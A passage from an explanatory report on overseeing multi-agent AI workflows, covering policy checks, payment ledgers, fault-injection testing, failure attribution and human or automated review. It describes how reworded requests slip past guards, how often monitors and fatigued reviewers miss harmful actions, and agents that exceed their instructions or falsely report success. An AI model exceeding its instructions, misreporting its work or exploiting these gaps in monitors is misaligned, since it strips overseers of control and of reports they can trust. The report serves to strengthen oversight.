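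The layer can also reduce the seller's profit. With GPT-5.4, the average seller reward (profit minus a small penalty for each round) fell from 26.95 to 18.39. Shi and colleagues attribute such falls to the loss of gains that depended on violations. But they acknowledge that the fixed price rule can restrict an agent's bargaining, and that a buyer who worked out the rule could hold out for the minimum price.

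Even with no violations in 50 negotiations, the true violation rate could be nearly 6 per cent. Shi and colleagues also warn that indirect wording might evade the checks. The test involved one seller agent and one buyer, so it supports runtime checks in general but doesn't show how well they work along a chain of delegations.

### IBM's policy system

IBM's open-source agent CUGA combines checks with instructions. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe five points at which company policies can intervene:

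- An intent guard can block a request before the agent starts work.
- A playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt.
- A tool guide adds advice or warnings to the description of a tool.
- Tool approval pauses the workflow before a sensitive tool runs, until a person confirms (a company can also configure automatic approval).
- An output formatter rewrites or restructures the final answer.

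Only the intent guard and tool approval operate outside the model and can stop an action. A demonstration shows why the position of a check matters. The intent guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database, but a reworded request gets past it. The agent then writes code to delete a database, and tool approval stops the code from running. The guard checks the request for certain words and meanings, while tool approval checks which tool the agent is about to use, so rewording the request doesn't get around tool approval.

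The researchers measured task success on 27 insurance customer service tasks and 26 office tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Success without policies | Success with policies | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 53% |
| Insurance | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 56% |
| Insurance | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 93% |
| Office | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 78% |
| Office | GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 226% |
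| Office | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 45% |

These gains are large, but they are weak evidence for enforcement. In a closer analysis of the office tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 46.2 per cent with no policies to 71.8 with two and 78.2 with five. The appendix lists the five policies as four playbooks and a tool guide, all of which instruct the model. One instructs the agent to divide a total by the number of cases when a user asks for an average.

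The policies also seem to have come from studying failures on the same 26 tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. Shlomov and colleagues don't report how often the agent broke a rule or how much delay the policies added. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that specific instructions help than that the policies prevent forbidden actions.

### Two payments at the same moment

Software that adds up earlier payments can still let agents exceed a cap if two of them act at the same moment. Suppose a customer may receive at most 40 dollars and has already received 20. Two agents, each allowed to pay up to 20 dollars, both try to pay her 15 at the same time. The software may approve both, because either payment alone would bring her total to only 35 dollars, and she would then have received 50.

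| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total: $20 | Reads the total: $20 | $20 |
| 2 | Calculates 20 + 15 = 35, within the cap | Calculates 20 + 15 = 35, within the cap | $20 |
| 3 | Pays $15 | Pays $15 | $50 |

Both agents had valid identities and permissions and did the sum correctly, but the total was out of date by the time they paid. Ma and colleagues applied their compensation repair to a case that was easier because their agents paid in turn.

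The remedy is to check the total and reserve the money in one operation that no other request can interrupt (programmers call this an atomic operation). The ledger approves a new payment only if:

paid + reserved + new payment ≤ cap

Agent A's request arrives first. The sum is 20 + 0 + 15 = 35, so the ledger reserves 15 dollars for it. For Agent B's request, the sum is 20 + 15 + 15 = 50, so the ledger refuses it, even if Agent A's money hasn't left the bank yet.

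After the payment succeeds, the ledger moves the 15 dollars from reserved to paid. If the payment definitely fails, the ledger releases the reservation. If the bank's reply never arrives, the ledger should keep the reservation until a person or system confirms the outcome, because releasing it sooner could allow a second payment when the first had already succeeded.

Every payment system has to use the same ledger, or an agent could exceed the cap by paying through another system. If the ledger is unavailable, the company has to stop payments or risk overspending. It could avoid depending on the ledger by splitting the remaining 20 dollars evenly between the two agents, but then neither could make a 15-dollar payment that the cap permits.

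### Undoing an action

Some mistakes will still get through, and a shutdown may leave a task half finished. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that a company can return its agents to the last known good state.

Restoring the agents doesn't undo everything they did. If the insurer restores its payment agent to its state before it paid the garage claim, the customer still has the money, and the agent, with no record of the payment, may pay her again. The insurer therefore has to keep the ledger of completed payments outside the part of the system it rolls back.

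Some actions are also harder to reverse than others. Software can restore an earlier version of a claim record, although other agents may already have acted on the wrong one. The insurer can ask for a payment back but may not get it. If an agent emails a medical record to the wrong person, the insurer can send a correction, but that doesn't undo the disclosure.

A workflow should therefore do its reversible work first and leave the irreversible step until every check has passed. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cancellation window. If the insurer holds each approved payment for an hour before sending it, a person or another check can cancel it in that time. But every customer then waits an extra hour, including those whose claims were correct.

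### What a check has to know

Shi and colleagues distinguish constraints that are visible to their control layer from those that aren't, and the software can enforce only the visible ones. If the company's lawyers have agreed to keep a file confidential but nobody has added that restriction to the policy system, the personnel agent could release the file without failing any check.

Software also can't apply a vague rule, as Li and colleagues accept. If a rule lets managers see personal data "when they have a good reason", a person may have to decide whether a reason is good.

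The delegated task is often the vaguest of the three limits on the personnel agent. South describes systems in which a user approves a goal in ordinary language, such as booking travel for a conference, and software translates it into specific permissions. If a model does the translating, it may grant more access than the task needs, and every later check would then enforce the wrong limits. A company could instead write fixed sets of permissions for common tasks, but these would handle unusual requests less well.

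Very narrow permissions also have a drawback. An agent that keeps running into limits will keep asking people for access, and NIST warns that those people may start to click "allow" without thinking.

Even a precise rule gives the wrong result if its information is wrong. If the personnel database still lists the manager under her old department, a fresh check on Wednesday will approve her request just as Monday's did. Combining information creates another problem, which Booth and colleagues raise as an open question. The manager may be entitled to see both her team's absence dates and their shared calendar, but an agent that combines them might reveal that one employee visits a cancer clinic every third Thursday.

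## How can a whole workflow be tested and its failures traced?

A company can test each agent, then each handoff, then the whole workflow in a sandbox (a copy that can't affect real customers or money), and then release it to a small share of real cases. Each stage takes many runs, because a workflow can handle the same case correctly one time and wrongly the next. A complete trace helps to explain a failed run, but the best automatic methods of 2026 fail to identify the exact step that went wrong in about half of failures, and they fail more often when the trace is long.

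### Why testing each agent is not enough

Suppose the insurer tests its assessor on 500 claim records written by its staff, and the assessor decides them all correctly. In the workflow, the intake agent writes the records and may leave out details that the staff always included. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same problem in military systems, where an agent inside a larger system no longer receives the input that its testers supplied, and nobody can fully specify in advance what the agents will send one another.

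Agents can also break a rule together while each stays within its own limit, as in the compensation workflow. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, an agent that can change a customer's bank details and another that can send payments could together redirect a payout to a stranger. The papers do not prove that such combinations are common.

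*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to test how agents behave together even if each has passed its own safety evaluation. Tests of single agents are still worth running first, because they take few resources and a failure has only one possible source.

### A test sequence for the garage claim

Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then making the tests more realistic as confidence grows. For the garage claim, the sequence could look like this:

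| Stage | Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Give the assessor complete records with known correct decisions | Poor records from the intake agent |
| Each handoff | Compare the assessor's decision from the intake agent's record with its decision from the original documents | Problems that build up over several steps or claims |
| Full runs in a sandbox | Process hundreds of storm claims at once and compare the total payout with the storm cap | Events that are rare in the test claims |
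| Injected faults | Withdraw an approval, delay a reply or supply contradictory records | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Limited release | Process a small share of real claims with a low payment limit | Failures too rare to appear in a small share |

The insurer should score full runs by the final state of the ledger and the claim records. If it relies on the agents' own messages, it may count a payment that an agent reported but never made.

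### Injecting a withdrawn approval

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces its use in live systems to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools for checking that the company's service could withstand failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. If staff withdraw an approval partway through one insurance claim in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 ordinary runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this once, but with fault injection they can make it happen in every run.

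Suppose the assessor approves 4,000 dollars for the garage. Before the payment agent sends the money, the policy team discovers that the cover had lapsed and withdraws the approval. The insurer could run 100 such claims, and the same 100 claims without the withdrawal. The results here are made up:

| Measure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | An agent or a runtime check registers the withdrawal | 90 of 100 |
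| Passed on | The new status reaches the payment step | 82 of 100 |
| Acted on | No payment goes out | 80 of 100 |
| Recovered from | The insurer cancels or gets back a wrong payment | 12 of 20 |
| Legitimate claims complete | The claims without a withdrawal receive the right amount, once | 96 of 100 |

Eight customers keep money they weren't owed. A test of the outcome alone would find the 20 wrong payments, but not that the payment step lacked the new status in 18 of them. The insurer should therefore work first on how the withdrawal reaches the payment agent. The last measure is included because a workflow that refused every payment would score perfectly on the third.

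The insurer should inject the withdrawal at three different times: before the payment agent reads the approval, after it reads the approval but before it pays, and after it pays, when only recovery is possible. The insurer should also withdraw the approval of another claim by the same customer and check that the garage claim still goes through.

A withdrawn approval may be harder for agents to handle than a broken tool, because it doesn't cause a crash. *AgentCheck* (2026) injected twelve kinds of fault into the tool results that five agents received. On average, the agents passed about 92 per cent of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48 per cent of those in which it returned bad data. Each agent worked alone, so the tests don't show whether a second agent would have noticed the bad data.

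Writing down an injected fault's expected consequences before the run lets software check for them. In *TRACE* (2026), one such fault is an outdated instruction that sends invoices under 50,000 dollars down the ordinary payment route, when the current limit is 25,000. The fault's definition specifies that a 45,000-dollar invoice will take the wrong route and that later steps will ignore its pending approval.

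Many injected faults don't change the final result. *VERSE* (2026) injected 3,868 single faults into successful runs and replayed them, and only 1,382 of the runs (36 per cent) failed. In the rest, the agents may have recovered or the fault may not have mattered, and only the intermediate measures can show which happened. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) helps by recording matching traces with and without the fault, but people still have to compare them.

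### How many runs are enough?

If a workflow fails at a rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that *n* clean runs leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 100 runs without a failure, *p* is 2.95 per cent. The workflow could still fail on about 3 per cent of claims, or 300 in every 10,000. One failure in the 100 runs would raise the limit to about 4.7 per cent.

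| True failure rate | Chance that 100 runs show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 3% | 4.8% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Small samples provide little evidence of a tool's reliability. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a tool that flags faulty steps raised no false alarms in 21 clean cases, but the paper notes that the true false-alarm rate could still be about 13 per cent.

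The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the cases the workflow will handle in use. A hundred runs of the garage claim show how reliably the workflow handles that claim, but they provide almost no information about how it handles burst pipes. The insurer needs a random sample of claims to estimate the failure rate across all claims, and repeated runs of the same claim to measure how much the outcome varies by chance.

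*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes testing agents with fewer runs. It adjusts the number of runs to how much an agent's behaviour varies, and reports that this cuts the number by a factor of four to seven for stable agents. It also applies some checks to recorded traces, which requires no new runs. But an agent can look stable in 50 runs and still make a serious mistake in one run out of 1,000, so using fewer runs works better for finding common failures than rare ones.

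### Retesting after a change

A new prompt, model or tool for one agent can change what the others receive. If the policy lookup starts to return amounts in cents, an unchanged assessor may approve 400,000 dollars for the garage instead of 4,000. After a change to the assessor, the insurer should repeat the assessor's own tests, the tests of the handoffs to and from it, and the full runs with and without injected faults.

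Switching to a stronger model can make a workflow perform worse. *MuninAI* (2026) cites results from the benchmark AstaBench, where a stronger model slightly improved a general-purpose agent but lowered the scores of several specialised agents built around earlier models. The effect can depend on other parts of the system. In *MDIA* (2026), a team of medical agents scored 1.65 percentage points lower when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in one role. After the developers corrected how the system handled multi-turn conversations, the same replacement raised the score.

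Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, reported that a supplier's model update could alter their whole system even when they had changed nothing themselves. A company can guard against this by keeping the same model version where the supplier allows it, and by running a small set of tests on a schedule.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that a company suspend an agent as soon as its model version changes and reinstate it only after it passes validation again. Claims would have to wait until then, unless the supplier still offers the old version. The developers of MuninAI report that their test suite takes one night per model, which suggests the wait could be short. Their tests also uncovered an error in the test software itself, so a sudden change in scores doesn't always come from the agents.

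Retesting needs more runs than a first test if the workflow already fails sometimes. The insurer would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

### When the record is incomplete

Reid and colleagues distinguish three obstacles to finding out why a run failed: the record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or the harm may have no single decisive step.

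Suppose the log of the garage claim shows that the payment agent sent 4,000 dollars after the policy team withdrew its approval. If the log contains only what each agent wrote, it can't show whether the payment agent had received notice of the withdrawal. The fault could lie in the payment agent or in whatever should have delivered the notice.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much complete traces help in locating failures. An LLM-based tool examined 220 failed runs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. With complete traces, it named the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent.

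### When the decisive step is hard to find

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the starting point for research on this problem. It presents Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, with 184 failures in all. It defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would turn the failure into a success. If there are several such mistakes, the earliest one counts.

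Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels. It identified the agent at fault most accurately, in 53.5 per cent of cases, when it read the whole log at once. It identified the faulty step most accurately, in 14.2 per cent of cases, when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. Picking a step at random would have been right in about 12 per cent of cases. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

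Results have improved a great deal since then:

| Method and data | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on Who&When, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Filter plus LLM on Who&When, 2026 | 184 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| The same method, on the hand-built system's runs only | 58 | 72.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5, on the shorter Who&When runs only | 126 | – | 45.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on the same shorter runs | 126 | – | 45–50% |
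| LLM-based tool with complete traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same data, with parts of the run repeated | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that learns what successful runs look like. It picks out the most unusual 20 per cent of steps in a failed run and passes them, with their neighbouring steps, to an existing LLM-based method. The filter raised that method's accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure from 41.9 to 50 per cent. On the 58 runs from a hand-built system, which are generally longer and more complex, the method with the filter was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

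The results for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 come from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*. They left out those 58 runs, so their figures don't cover long workflows. The last two rows come from Chen and colleagues, whose tool had the correct answer to each task. When it did not have the answer, its accuracy with complete traces fell to 59.1 per cent for identifying the agent and 26.1 per cent for identifying the step. An insurer investigating a disputed payout may not know the correct amount either.

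The rows also use different rules for assigning blame. If an agent invents a fact and a later checker should have caught it, Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the workflow could still have recovered until then. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule would usually assign it to the earlier agent. A company has to choose a rule before it can judge whether a tool identifies the right agent.

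Larger datasets avoid the uncertainty of human labels by injecting the errors. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, has 12,326 failed runs, each made by adding one error to a successful run, so researchers know which step caused the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this dataset that can reveal that step. On another dataset, a simple program that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall because it did better on injected errors and worse on natural ones. High accuracy on injected errors may therefore not carry over to the mistakes agents make on their own.

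An automatic diagnosis is more useful for narrowing the search for a mistake than for pinpointing it. In *VERSE*, the diagnosis identified the exact step in 36.9 per cent of 1,354 failures with a known injected fault, and came within one step in 57.3 per cent. Someone can then read the few steps around the suggested one, or rerun the workflow from that point with the suspected mistake corrected. Diagnoses are also more reliable when combined across many failures. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' tests on the hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though many individual diagnoses were wrong.

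### When no single step caused the harm

Failed runs often contain several errors. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) reports an average of 2.0 per trace in customer service tasks and 6.2 in web research. A failure may also have no decisive step, because several individually reasonable actions together caused the harm.

In the 65-dollar compensation run, cancelling any one of the five payments and keeping the rest would still leave the total above the 40-dollar cap. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition also allows the later steps to change, so it would probably select the fourth payment, which took the total over the cap. But if the same agents had paid in a different order, another agent's payment would have done so.

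Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. For repairs, it is more useful to check each step in the trace against the rule than to look for one agent at fault. A running total after each payment would show when the workflow broke the cap and that nothing checked the total beforehand. Ma and colleagues' audit method also starts from the company's policies, and can identify the workflow's design as the cause of a failure. None of these findings determines who is legally responsible.

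### What a trace should record

Chen and colleagues' traces include the task, the design of the system, each agent's prompt and tools, and the full input, output and tool results for every step. Reid and colleagues add changes to shared records and an identity for each running copy of an agent. For the garage claim, this would mean:

| What to record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
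| Order and time of every step | Approval withdrawn at 10:42, payment sent at 10:43 | Could the payment agent have known? |
| Agent copy, with its model, prompt and tool versions | The second copy of the payment agent, on a model installed on Monday | Did a recent change cause the failure? |
| Everything the agent received | The claim record, with the approval still marked as valid | Was its information out of date? |
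| What the agent produced | A request to pay 4,000 dollars, with a short reason | Did it misread what it received? |
| Tool calls and results | The payment request and the bank's reply | Did the money leave? |
| Record changes and runtime checks | A check that allowed the payment, and the rule it applied | Why did nothing stop it? |

The agent's stated reason is useful evidence, but Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its decision.

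Recording every input takes much more space than recording outputs alone, because each agent may receive the whole history again. Suppose a claim takes ten steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and each agent reads everything so far. The steps add 20,000 tokens of new text, but the inputs total 110,000 tokens. At about four bytes per token, 1,000 claims a day would produce about 160 gigabytes of inputs a year, not counting photographs. That is cheap to store but expensive for an LLM to read, so the insurer might audit only failed runs and a sample of the others. It can also store each document once and have the trace refer to the exact version.

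Privacy is the more serious drawback. Each agent receives only part of the garage claim, but anyone who can open the full trace sees the photographs, the claim history and the customer's bank details together. The insurer can restrict access, set a deletion date and replace the account number with a code. Each account number has to get the same code every time it appears, or an investigator couldn't tell whether the money went to the wrong account.

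Removing personal details from a dataset after it is published may not make them private. Zhao and colleagues collected public descriptions of agents' tasks, some of which contained their authors' contact details. They deleted the descriptions from their dataset, but people can still find them in earlier public versions.

### From the sandbox to real claims

Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between what current tests of multi-agent systems measure and what happens in use. Sandboxes simplify the environment, while in live use agents adapt to one another, and the agents and the links between them may change. Real customers also do things that a simulated customer may not, such as sending the same claim twice because nobody has replied.

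The insurer can narrow the gap by first letting the agents process real claims without issuing payments, and comparing their decisions with those of its claims handlers. This tests the agents on real documents, but not on customers' reactions to their decisions. The insurer could then let the agents pay a small number of low-value claims, and turn each failure into a new test for the sandbox.

An early run without failures is weak evidence that the workflow is reliable. If it fails on one claim in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that the first 300 claims will show no failure. A release in a month without a storm also won't test the storm cap. The insurer could run last year's storm claims through the sandbox, all arriving within the same few hours, and keep the low payment limit until the workflow has processed claims from a real storm.

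## Who should review the agents' work, and at which points?

A person should approve the few actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo, such as large payments. Software or a separate monitoring agent can check most of the rest, and reversible work may need only occasional review afterwards. Having a person approve everything takes a large staff, and people who see hundreds of harmless requests often approve a dangerous one too.

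### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Can it stop the work? | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Often only the next action | Yes, before each action | Many staff and a delay at every step | The person approves out of habit |
| A person approves selected actions | The actions that a rule or filter picks out, with any evidence attached | Yes, but only those actions | Few staff, plus the filter | The filter misses a harmful action, or the person approves it |
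| An orchestrator reviews its workers | Its own plan and what the workers report | It can reject a result, but a worker may already have acted | Extra tokens | It accepts finished work as correct work |
| A separate agent monitors all the others | Whatever parts of the trace the company supplies | Only if software holds each action until the monitor responds | Extra tokens and some delay | It misses harmful actions or raises too many false alarms |

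A company can combine several safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that any reviewer also needs a basis for judgment that doesn't depend on the agent, and the power to stop an action in time. A reviewer who reads only the assessor's own summary, or reads it after the money has been paid, can't do much about a wrong payout.

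### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose ten agents each take 60 actions an hour, or 600 in total. If a person needs three minutes to review an action, reviewing all of them takes 1,800 minutes every hour, which would need 30 people working without breaks. If a filter sends only 3 per cent of actions to a person, the 18 reviews take 54 minutes, which one person can just manage.

If 1 per cent of the actions, or 6 an hour, are harmful, the filter flags 80 per cent of them (4.8) and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those flagged (4.32). About 1.7 harmful actions an hour still pass, because the filter misses 1.2 and the reviewer approves about 0.5.

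If 30 people also caught 90 per cent, only 0.6 harmful actions an hour would pass. But they would be looking for one harmful action in every 100, while more than a quarter of the filtered actions are harmful. The result depends heavily on how well people keep up their attention:

| Share of harmful actions that reviewers catch | Pass per hour if 30 people review everything | Pass per hour if one person reviews the flagged 3% |
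|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 14% | 5.2 | 5.3 |

If the single reviewer catches 90 per cent, the 30 people would have to catch at least 72 per cent to do as well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point with a model in which reviewers tire, so sending them more actions can make the outcome less safe. That result comes from modelling, not from a study of people.

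### Why people approve harmful actions

The 14 per cent in the table is close to the result of a large test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through, the test replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

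Anthropic published this study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. In ordinary use, developers approve 97 per cent of such requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same developers reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them. This suggests they read plans more closely than single commands, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

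The testers also added almost nothing to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Reid and colleagues describe two mechanisms behind such results. In automation bias, reviewers trust an automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task. In decision fatigue, repeated requests wear down reviewers' scrutiny until they approve by reflex. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work.

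Some people turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

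Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. Others saw only ten actions, selected by a model. These ten included all seven that went beyond the request, but this group blocked only 53.9 per cent of the seven.

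A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked about. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the seven actions. The session was too short to cause much fatigue. Some participants may have liked the extras, which included 12 dollars of travel insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a lapse.

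Reviewers may not notice when their own attention slips. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code which passed the visible checks. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the task.

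### Decisions spread across several steps

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a problem that isn't visible in the request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can't tell from the request that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

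When several agents work together, the step that explains an approval request may be in another agent's record. The approver then has to keep track of the plan, the earlier actions and the current state of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current interfaces don't support this.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval screen to see what would help reviewers. They assigned 20 volunteers to each version, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

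| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

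The last screen showed, for instance, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the instructions. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the information at all. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the organised screen.

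Half the requests these volunteers saw were harmful. In a company where one request in 100 is harmful, reviewers would probably do worse. At 33 seconds per action, the staffing estimate for reviewing all 600 actions would fall from 30 people to about six.

Any account of the agents' combined effect has to be based on their recorded actions, because an agent may describe its own work wrongly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people judged finished runs of a web agent. If the agent wrongly noted that it had met a requirement, the screen showed that requirement as met. Hossain and colleagues report that the study's interface helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

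### Orchestrators as reviewers

An orchestrator already receives its workers' results, so having it review them takes little extra work. But *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that orchestration software confirms only that an agent followed the procedure and reported that it had finished. On the garage claim, the orchestrator could confirm that the assessor returned a decision and an amount, and pass both on even though the cover had lapsed.

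An orchestrator built on an LLM can also judge the content. Anthropic considered strong models increasingly able to do this, but newer results are less encouraging. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review finished code, half of it wrong. Seven accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but also rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct code. The faults were hard to spot, since the agents that wrote the code had submitted it as complete. An orchestrator may know more about the task than these reviewers did, but if it gave the assessor a wrong instruction, the same mistake may lead it to accept the result.

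An outside test helped more. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 51 per cent of the chains. That rose to 59 per cent when they were told each time a request failed verification and had one chance to repair the work.

The timing of review matters because requests that started from code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often. Once an agent had repaired the mistake, later requests did as well as if it had never happened. A company should therefore check important work before the next agent uses it, not only at the end of the workflow.

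### Separate monitoring agents

The classifier in Claude Code is a monitor of this kind. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so these can't sway it. It also doesn't read tool results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first check flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the flagged ones reduces this to 0.4 per cent.

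When an orchestrator agent delegates to a worker agent, the classifier checks the task before the worker receives it and the worker's actions before the result is returned. The first check is needed because the worker receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it came from the user, so even a task the user never wanted looks authorised. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks a person.

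The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

False alarms can overwhelm reviewers even when the rate seems low. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested an LLM auditor on recorded safe and unsafe agent runs. The table applies the auditor's rates to 1,000 claims, 10 of which contain a harmful action.

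| Version | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run | Correct alarms per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 | 8 | 117 |
| Audit only when tuned rules call for it | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 | 7 | 58 |

The paper also simulated two attacks on groups of agents, but these rates come from its other test set. The closest evidence on multi-agent business workflows still comes from Ma and colleagues' auditor, whose detection rate depended heavily on the model.

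A monitor also needs access to enough of the workflow. Hossain and colleagues built one that records where each file came from and compares every proposed action with the user's instructions. It caught 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that were spread over several steps, but only 16 of them when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps.

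An LLM isn't always the best monitor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for runs in which an agent falsely claimed success. If a company could have a person review 10 per cent of runs, a simple classifier based on word patterns would find 72 per cent of the false claims, though half its alarms would be false. The best LLM judge would find 13 per cent, barely more than the 10 per cent found by picking runs at random. An insurer should therefore test any monitor on its own past failures, especially if the monitor uses the same model as the agents and may share their mistakes.

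### A review plan for the garage claim

The insurer could begin with a plan like this, whose thresholds are only examples:

| Event | Does the work wait? | Who reviews it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
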